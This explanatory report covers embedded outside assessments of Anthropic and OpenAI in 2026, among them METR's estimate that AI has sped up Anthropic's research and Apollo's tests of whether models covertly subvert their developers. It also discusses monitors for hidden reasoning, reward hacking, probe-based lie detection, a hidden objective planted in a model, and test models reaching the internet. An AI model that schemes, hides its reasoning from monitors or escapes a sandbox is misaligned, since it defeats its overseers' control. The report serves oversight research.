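Readers can follow the part of the calculation that uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, so Anthropic had made nearly two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. METR could include models that Anthropic never released, because METR knew when most employees had begun to use them.

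The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method mattered more. Task difficulty has no natural unit, so an analyst has to assume how difficulty is distributed across the benchmarks before deciding whether one gain is larger than another. Brinsa reports that different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

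The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. The 1.9 figure is therefore decent evidence that progress accelerated somewhat, but weak evidence of how much. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence the public has not seen.

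*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that although Anthropic was using more computing power for training, METR ruled out faster growth in computing as the explanation for the acceleration. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring had been the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution to the increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

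A doubling sounds modest beside the figures that Anthropic's staff gave for their own productivity. The figures measure different things.

| What sped up | By how much | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day by a typical engineer, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Research staff's output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, by their own estimate in March 2026 | About 4 times | Anthropic |
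| Staff's own work with the best internal model, by their own estimate in October 2026 | About 12 times | Brinsa |
| Improvement of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | METR |

Anthropic said the first figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The figure of 12 came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on the company's chat system, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

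Even so, staff could be right about their own work even if the models improved only twice as fast. Suppose tasks that used to take 55% of a project's time become 12 times faster with AI, while the rest, such as waiting for a training run, takes as long as before. The whole project would then take just under half as long. AI may also make it easy to try many ideas that turn out to be useless. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more of them.

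### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already stated publicly, in its August 2026 Risk Report, that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga (2026) explained that this was relative to the speed of the work without AI. Anthropic added that it had become less confident in this judgement, because its models were doing so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure improvements.

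METR's staff could read the private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in this version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

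The public sentence was narrowly accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But the difference is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR's main estimate in November, of a related quantity, had an error of at least several tenths in each direction. With an error that large, the true figure behind a result of 1.97 could be above or below 2. A reader who saw only "not yet" would reasonably have supposed that Anthropic was clearly below 2.

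The wording also bore on whether Anthropic had crossed the early warning threshold for AI's effect on research in its own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying, after she read her colleagues' November assessment, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

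In its earlier reviews of Anthropic's redactions, METR assessed whether the company was right to remove particular passages. Here METR checked whether a public sentence gave a fair impression of the private estimate behind it, which someone with only the public report could not have done. But readers waited about twelve weeks for the correction, which is long enough for the models in question to become out of date in a field where the pace of research may have doubled.

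### What a reader can still check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, a far broader right than the one it announced in October. The assessment had begun a month before Amodei's pledge, which probably explains the difference. Whether Anthropic could have made the same cuts under the October terms depends on how the two sides define the categories.

The most consequential cuts may concern the future pace of Anthropic's research. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this research from accelerating further over the next year. Possible bottlenecks include shortages of computing power for experiments and of good ideas. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks, so the public has little means of testing METR's conclusion.

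The redacted evidence was also hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts with the same evidence might have judged differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

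Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded this explanation but did not endorse it. In its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR had examined the company's reasons and mostly accepted them.

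Outsiders can check part of the assessment by testing Anthropic's released models and recalculating their trend. The result would be less striking than METR's, because on public models alone one can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR's chart also includes newer internal models, which make a lasting acceleration look more likely. Outsiders can check those models' scores only if Anthropic later releases them.

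Readers can also compare METR's 1.9 with the acceleration of about 1.7 that Anthropic reported in an earlier system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Mowshowitz attributes the rise to the newer internal models. The two figures are fairly close, but both depend on scores from Anthropic, so an error in those scores would affect both. Anthropic also says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Its staff know the hidden evidence better than anyone, but the company benefits from news that its product makes its own researchers much faster.

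The claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that nothing obvious will stop it matter most for predicting the next few years, and they are the hardest to check. The second is a forecast, so Anthropic's progress during 2027 will test it without anyone having to read the redacted passages, but probably too late to help a legislator decide whether to restrict such research.

### The request from Parliament

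On 27 November Liam Byrne wrote to Anthropic on behalf of his House of Commons committee. He asked for METR's full report by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic provided neither. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) gave one reason for all the cuts, that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. It did not call the information a trade secret. The legal definition of a trade secret requires the owner to have taken steps to protect it, whereas a company can call almost anything its rivals would like to know commercially sensitive. A separate reason for each cut might have shown how many met the stricter standard.

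White agreed that METR's findings were serious and that the committee was right to examine them. She pointed to Anthropic's work with the UK AI Security Institute and to Amodei's latest essay, in which he proposed five principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic was therefore recommending that governments limit how fast AI improves itself while withholding from a legislature much of the best evidence of how fast that is happening. Declining to publish the details is consistent with that recommendation if they really would help rivals speed up, because publishing them would then worsen the race that Amodei wants to slow. Byrne (2026), however, wrote that Anthropic's explanation reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

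In his reply, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The argument about rivals is much weaker against this request, because rivals would learn nothing unless somebody on the committee leaked the document. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since each additional reader adds some risk, but it had already accepted that risk with METR. It could also offer a reading room and forbid notes, the terms that members of the US Congress accepted in 2008.

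Members of Parliament who read a confidential copy could see whether METR had described the evidence fairly and whether the cuts looked reasonable. They would need expert help to judge research data that METR and Anthropic themselves found hard to interpret. Like METR, they could give the public a conclusion but not the grounds for it. Still, a conclusion is more convincing when two readers with different loyalties reach it.

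A Commons committee can formally order someone to produce papers, but Parliament has little practical power to punish a refusal, especially by a company based abroad. The US Congress has stronger powers over an American company. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but he also gave the company credit for allowing the investigation and thought the redactions were acceptable if there was no other way to get a report.

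### The case against METR as a check

Gyges had argued in September, before the terms came out, that embedding METR at Anthropic would not provide meaningful oversight. Gyges's first objection was that the two organisations are too close. METR had disclosed social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, but Gyges thought the disclosure understated the problem. METR would probably have to withdraw, Gyges thought, under the rules for financial auditors, which treat close personal relationships as conflicts of interest.

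Some of the ties are financial. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving once funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, and Gyges traces $10 million of METR's more recent funding to the same funder through a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges concedes that METR seems to have mostly cut this tie and that nobody can prove the money was meant for METR from the start.

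METR's main defence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic is its record. It refuses payment for its assessments, discloses its ties, and has criticised Anthropic in public. In May it found the evidence in one section of Anthropic's Risk Report inadequate, and in November it told readers that "less than two" was a poor description of the company's own estimate. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and the public has not yet seen what METR would do if it concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model.

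The free tokens are harder to defend. Anthropic wrote that an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. METR says on its website that it uses companies' tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Gyges points out that tokens worth millions of dollars are a substantial gift even if METR receives no cash, but does not suggest that METR would resell them. METR could reduce this dependence by paying for the tokens it uses in general research and accepting free ones only for inspecting the company that supplies them.

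The second objection was that METR is too small. It had about 35 employees, of whom Gyges thought only a fraction worked directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic had thousands. Britain's centre for evaluating Huawei had 39 staff in 2019, more than METR had for all the AI companies it studies. METR's recent fundraising should let it grow, and it can focus on a few important questions instead of watching everything. The November assessment did this with two and a half people, but they could not also have checked the company's security or its handling of incidents in those eleven weeks.

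Gyges also objected that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, but listed this objection last and considered it the least important. Amodei's essay compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who can enter a bank without its consent. Gyges found the comparison seriously misleading because METR's staff would know that Anthropic could send them away if they became troublesome.

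This may be the most serious of the three objections, because more money could make METR larger and stricter rules could make it more independent, but neither would give it a right to stay. The October terms prevent Anthropic from blocking a report once METR has gathered the evidence, but they don't help an evaluator who has lost access to the building. Dismissing METR after such a public pledge would damage Anthropic's reputation, though letting the arrangement lapse or answering questions more slowly would probably damage it less.

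Gyges argued that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such a contract could run for a fixed number of years, list the records the company must produce, and require both sides to announce and explain ending the contract early.

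## OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that would examine its models and safety work from inside the company: the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", in response to a similar promise by Anthropic. The pilot falls short of that pledge, but at least two of the assessors have more freedom to publish than under OpenAI's earlier contracts.

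### The four assignments

Each assessor examines a different subject. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an assessor's access depends on what the evaluation requires and may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers.

| Assessor | Subject | Form of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, leading to two public reports |
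| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Continuing analysis, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the systems that monitor models | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary terms |
| Transluce | The tests OpenAI uses to judge whether its models behave as intended | A six-week pilot, leading to one public report |

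Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines its subject as "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

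The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if monitors could have missed the attempts. OpenAI already had reason to worry about the fourth. The reasoning of its Astra models had become harder to monitor, and one of its researchers had worked on explaining why, according to the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published the letter in October, after OpenAI dismissed them.

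METR's first assessment will cover only one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can test copies of the model saved at different stages of training, read records of what the model did, and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI chose the run, but it did so by size, which makes it less likely that the company picked one it knew to be free of misbehaviour.

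Goodfire's role is more like a hired consultant's. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work, though it welcomes the extra help. It also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may be hard to inspect a possible buyer impartially.

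### Transluce's terms

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published an unusually full account of its terms. Its staff will review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted). OpenAI relies on these tests when it describes its models to the public, and an unsafe model can pass a weak test.

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. It must also approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reasons to check people who will handle its secrets, but it could also use the check to keep out a troublesome investigator.

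The six weeks start in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. They can read the raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They may also run some of their own tests.

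If the assessors want to see more, OpenAI decides whether to let them. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the answers affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI more reason not to refuse, but Transluce can't request records it doesn't know about. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 had the same problem.

Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to two restrictions. One is that OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. These categories are much broader than the ones Anthropic announced for METR in October, since nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

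The second restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If its staff found that OpenAI's tests work well on older models but miss deception in the newest, internal-only one, the public report could include only the results for the older models. Yet the danger that embedded evaluation is meant to address often arises before release, as in the Hugging Face attack.

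Publication might become possible once OpenAI releases the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes an earlier contract that counted a model as non-public only if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed publication date. Transluce has not said whether its agreement works the same way. Even if it does, readers would learn of a problem only after the period of internal use had ended.

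Transluce describes the pilot as a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

### The board committee as a second reader

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it would first raise the dispute with its contact at the company, then with the company's executives and the committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly.

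The committee will therefore see what Transluce found about internal-only models, and it can compare the full report with the public one. If OpenAI's staff removed a passage as confidential and it described a failed safety test, the committee could ask why they removed it. Executives who know this have less reason to use redactions to hide bad news.

This second reader, the committee, can also act on what it reads. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would have authority to require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Neither METR nor the parliamentary committee that asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report has such power over any company.

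The committee is a weaker safeguard for the public than for the foundation. It is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of OpenAI's parent organisation. After the restructuring, almost all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Transluce's published terms do not require the committee to tell outsiders whether the redactions were fair. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, regulators can check a platform's redactions to its audit report.

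### Publishing the conditions of the work

In its final report, Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Readers would want to know who approved the staff, what OpenAI paid for, which requests it refused and which models Transluce could not discuss. These details would help readers judge how far to trust a favourable conclusion, though disclosing them doesn't widen an assessor's access. If every assessor used the same standard, readers could also compare the terms that different companies offer.

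Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Outside testers could not freely explain these things under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025. Those contracts treated their own terms and all output from unreleased models as confidential, and testers needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything.

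Apollo's redaction terms are also better than the old ones. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would not request redactions for that reason. The new rule could still be hard to apply, because an unfavourable finding will often rest on confidential evidence. But Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

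OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. In September it had set out seven principles for outside assessments, including that it should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could use, but there is less reason to wait when an assessor finds that an internal test is poorly designed, since an outsider can do little with that knowledge.

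### How the pilot compares with the pledge

Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Critics made the same complaint about the whole program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

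She also objected that none of them could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Formal documents record what a company decided, but chat messages may show that an engineer doubted a test or that a team skipped one to meet a deadline. An assessor who cannot read the messages has to rely on somebody mentioning these things.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. An assessor hired for a specific job may do it well and still miss a problem elsewhere in the company.

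Mowshowitz was more positive about the pilot, though he agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners and valuable investigations. But he noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks only for an external auditor or evaluator, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating, but hoped he was wrong and that the pilot would lead to fuller access.

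Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the depth of access, saying assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. Gaby Raila, the company's spokesperson, told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

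This argument has some merit. OpenAI is admitting four organisations at once, which increases the risk of leaks, and a narrow assignment can produce a more thorough answer than an open-ended one. However, the lack of standards was just as obvious in September, when Altman made his promise, and Anthropic had since given METR's staff wider access. OpenAI could reasonably say that it needed more time to keep the promise, but it has given no date for doing so.

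The assessors also accepted less than some of them had asked for. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had called for employee-equivalent access. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. Seven weeks later, Apollo agreed to a pilot with restricted access. Apollo may learn enough from the pilot to negotiate better terms, and refusing would have left the public with no assessment. But OpenAI gains the participation of a well-known evaluator without meeting the standard Apollo had set.

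### What employees may tell an assessor

OpenAI controls which employees Apollo can interview and how Apollo uses what they say. It keeps a list of approved contacts. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could check the monitoring records and report the gap if it found one. Without access to those records, it would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

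Attestation protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings, and gives readers a statement that OpenAI is accountable for. The requirement to report unapproved contacts is harder to justify, because an employee who thinks a manager is hiding something cannot tell Apollo in confidence. Apollo would have to involve the company first. For Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR could privately contact staff who volunteered.

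### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang about six weeks before it announced the pilot. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang managed programs on the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October.

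OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, and repeated this after they published their letter on 8 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not give the specific reasons or publicly link the dismissals to METR.

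Korbak said the company told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. All three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied giving The Information its story about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, accusing her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) summarises the researchers' view that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out on safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI denied this and said it had not abandoned its safety commitment.

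The public cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. Korbak may have given METR more than its agreement allowed, or OpenAI may have applied a rule that nobody had explained to him. Giving information to an inspector under a confidentiality agreement is much less dangerous to a company than giving it to a newspaper, but can still break the company's rules.

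Whichever account is true, the case may make other employees more cautious with inspectors. Someone appointed to help an inspector has to hand over confidential material and answer unexpected questions, often without time to consult a lawyer. If that person can be fired for a mistake, the safest course is to answer only what the inspector asks. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal one month could justify dismissal the next, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. They addressed their letter, which complained about how OpenAI treats staff who work with inspectors, to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. That committee may also hear Transluce's disputes.

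They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. METR instead became one of the four assessors. The pilot's access is narrower than Altman had promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason. The new rules on conversations at least give Apollo's contacts a clearer procedure than Korbak says he had. OpenAI could also promise in writing not to punish employees who answer an assessor's questions in good faith, and let the board committee review the dismissal of anyone who had recently done so.

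## How much access inspectors need and how secrets can be protected

The value of more access depends on the question an inspector is trying to answer, though AI companies and inspectors often negotiate as if more access always made an inspection better. New tools let an inspector run some tests on a model without seeing its weights, and let outsiders check which model produced an answer.

### Access, data and computing

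*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues against relying on queries alone. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise its reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. An inspector can try only a limited number of inputs, and her own assumptions influence which ones she chooses. She may also misjudge what caused an answer because she doesn't know how the developer designed the model. Casper and colleagues concluded that a rigorous audit may require white-box access and information about how the developer trained the model. A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues supports this conclusion. A team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that the researchers had hidden in the model, while a team that could only query it did not.

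That experiment compared very deep access with very little. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what each level of access in between adds, and whether more data or computing can make up for missing access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the inspector's job, and varied each probe's access to the inspected model, number of queries, and size.

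One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1, using 1,650 small models trained for the purpose. Access to the models' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough to use the extra queries. The quantity being estimated is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information an inspector needs.

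In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored how well probes detected this, from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. The score rose by 0.08 when they could also see the number behind each answer, and by a further 0.06 with the last of the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Adding the hidden layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. It is harder for a developer to fake all the calculations that lead to an answer than to swap a yes for a no.

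The third task, tested on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, was to tell whether a chatbot was lying. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data did not fully make up for lacking that first layer. Probes with no hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while probes with one layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

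These results suggest that an inspector checking a hiring tool for bias on a limited budget should pay for more queries before negotiating for access to the model's internals. They also suggest that, to check whether a model is lying, she should first ask for the values of one layer near the output. The developer can supply these without handing over the weights, but the inspector would then have to trust that they are genuine.

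The lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, and for models that chose a different answer under pressure, they sometimes did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made this worse, probably because the detectors learned features of one kind of lie. A real inspector would also lack the researchers' labelled examples of lies, and the models in the first two tasks were far simpler than a chatbot. The study is therefore better evidence that different tasks need different levels of access than it is a guide to how much access a particular inspection needs.

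Time and scope can limit an inspection as much as access to a model does. Goyal and colleagues cite METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

### The risks that inspectors create

When an inspector holds a company's secrets, they can also be stolen from the inspector. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held three workshops on this problem in late 2025, with support from Google. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, to rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table shows a selection of the ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

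| What the inspector can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that continues after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Model internals, reading only | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
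| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send queries can collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. Permission to change a model is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden fault that affects every later user.

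The ratings are rough judgements. The row for reading a model's internals covers everything from one layer's values to the complete weights, so it probably overstates the risk of the access that was most useful for detecting lies. Most of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite did not involve evaluators. One of the closest cases was in 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

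METR has since had two security incidents, which it described in August (METR, 2026). In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in an AI-written app switched off the login requirement, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for the key that gave METR access to an AI company's public models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

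METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens and produce odd error messages. The AI company had also granted the credits for free, so METR had no bill to watch and no spending limit. The free credits created a security problem as well as the conflict of interest that Gyges had criticised.

In the second incident, which began in early May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models spent weeks probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff. METR had accidentally left a way to query a database through its public website. The database was meant to hold only material from less sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly put some sensitive model data in it. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the flaw or took anything.

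METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and added alerts for unusual spending. The researcher in the March incident had no access to companies' secrets, which shows the value of METR's rule that only people working on a sensitive project may see its material. But that rule did not keep sensitive data out of the wrong database.

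The model being tested can also be a security risk. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside tests of their hacking ability, including one by Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers were using versions with reduced safeguards, which make an escape more dangerous.

### Private tests on a private model

An evaluator often has secrets too, such as her test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that an effective evaluation has to protect both sides, and that existing methods neglected the evaluator's privacy in particular. The developer can record any questions the evaluator sends to its computers, and the evaluator or a thief can copy any weights the developer sends to her.

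A secure enclave offers a way out. It is a protected area of a computer chip that runs agreed code on data which the machine's operator cannot read. A test could go as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, put the questions to it and calculate a score. Both can read the program.
2. The enclave loads the program. The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the enclave's software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
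3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. If anyone had altered the program, the fingerprint would be different.
4. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with her questions. They release the decryption keys only to an enclave with the right fingerprint.
5. The enclave decrypts the model and the questions in its protected memory and runs the test.
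6. The program releases the agreed result, such as a score, and nothing else.

The protection depends on what the program releases. If it released too much detail about the model's calculations, the evaluator might be able to reconstruct part of the model, so the developer has to consider what the result could reveal. The hardware can also fail. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, lists several known kinds of attack, including one in which an attacker infers secrets from side effects such as the time a calculation takes. The fingerprint helps because it lets the parties reject an enclave whose software has a known weakness.

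OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has organised trials of this method. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), a researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer without learning anything else about the system. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handles the requests and approvals.

The first trial, in December 2024, involved staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes it as a small-scale test. Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own, and the institute supplied a set of biology questions. The trial tested the method on an Nvidia chip and could not reveal anything about Claude.

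By August 2026 the partners could test a commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute examined Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's responses. Google DeepMind (2026) gives the same account and recommends the method for especially sensitive tests, such as those of hacking ability. The enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depended on the technology to keep their questions from Google. The model was also small and by then well behind Google's best.

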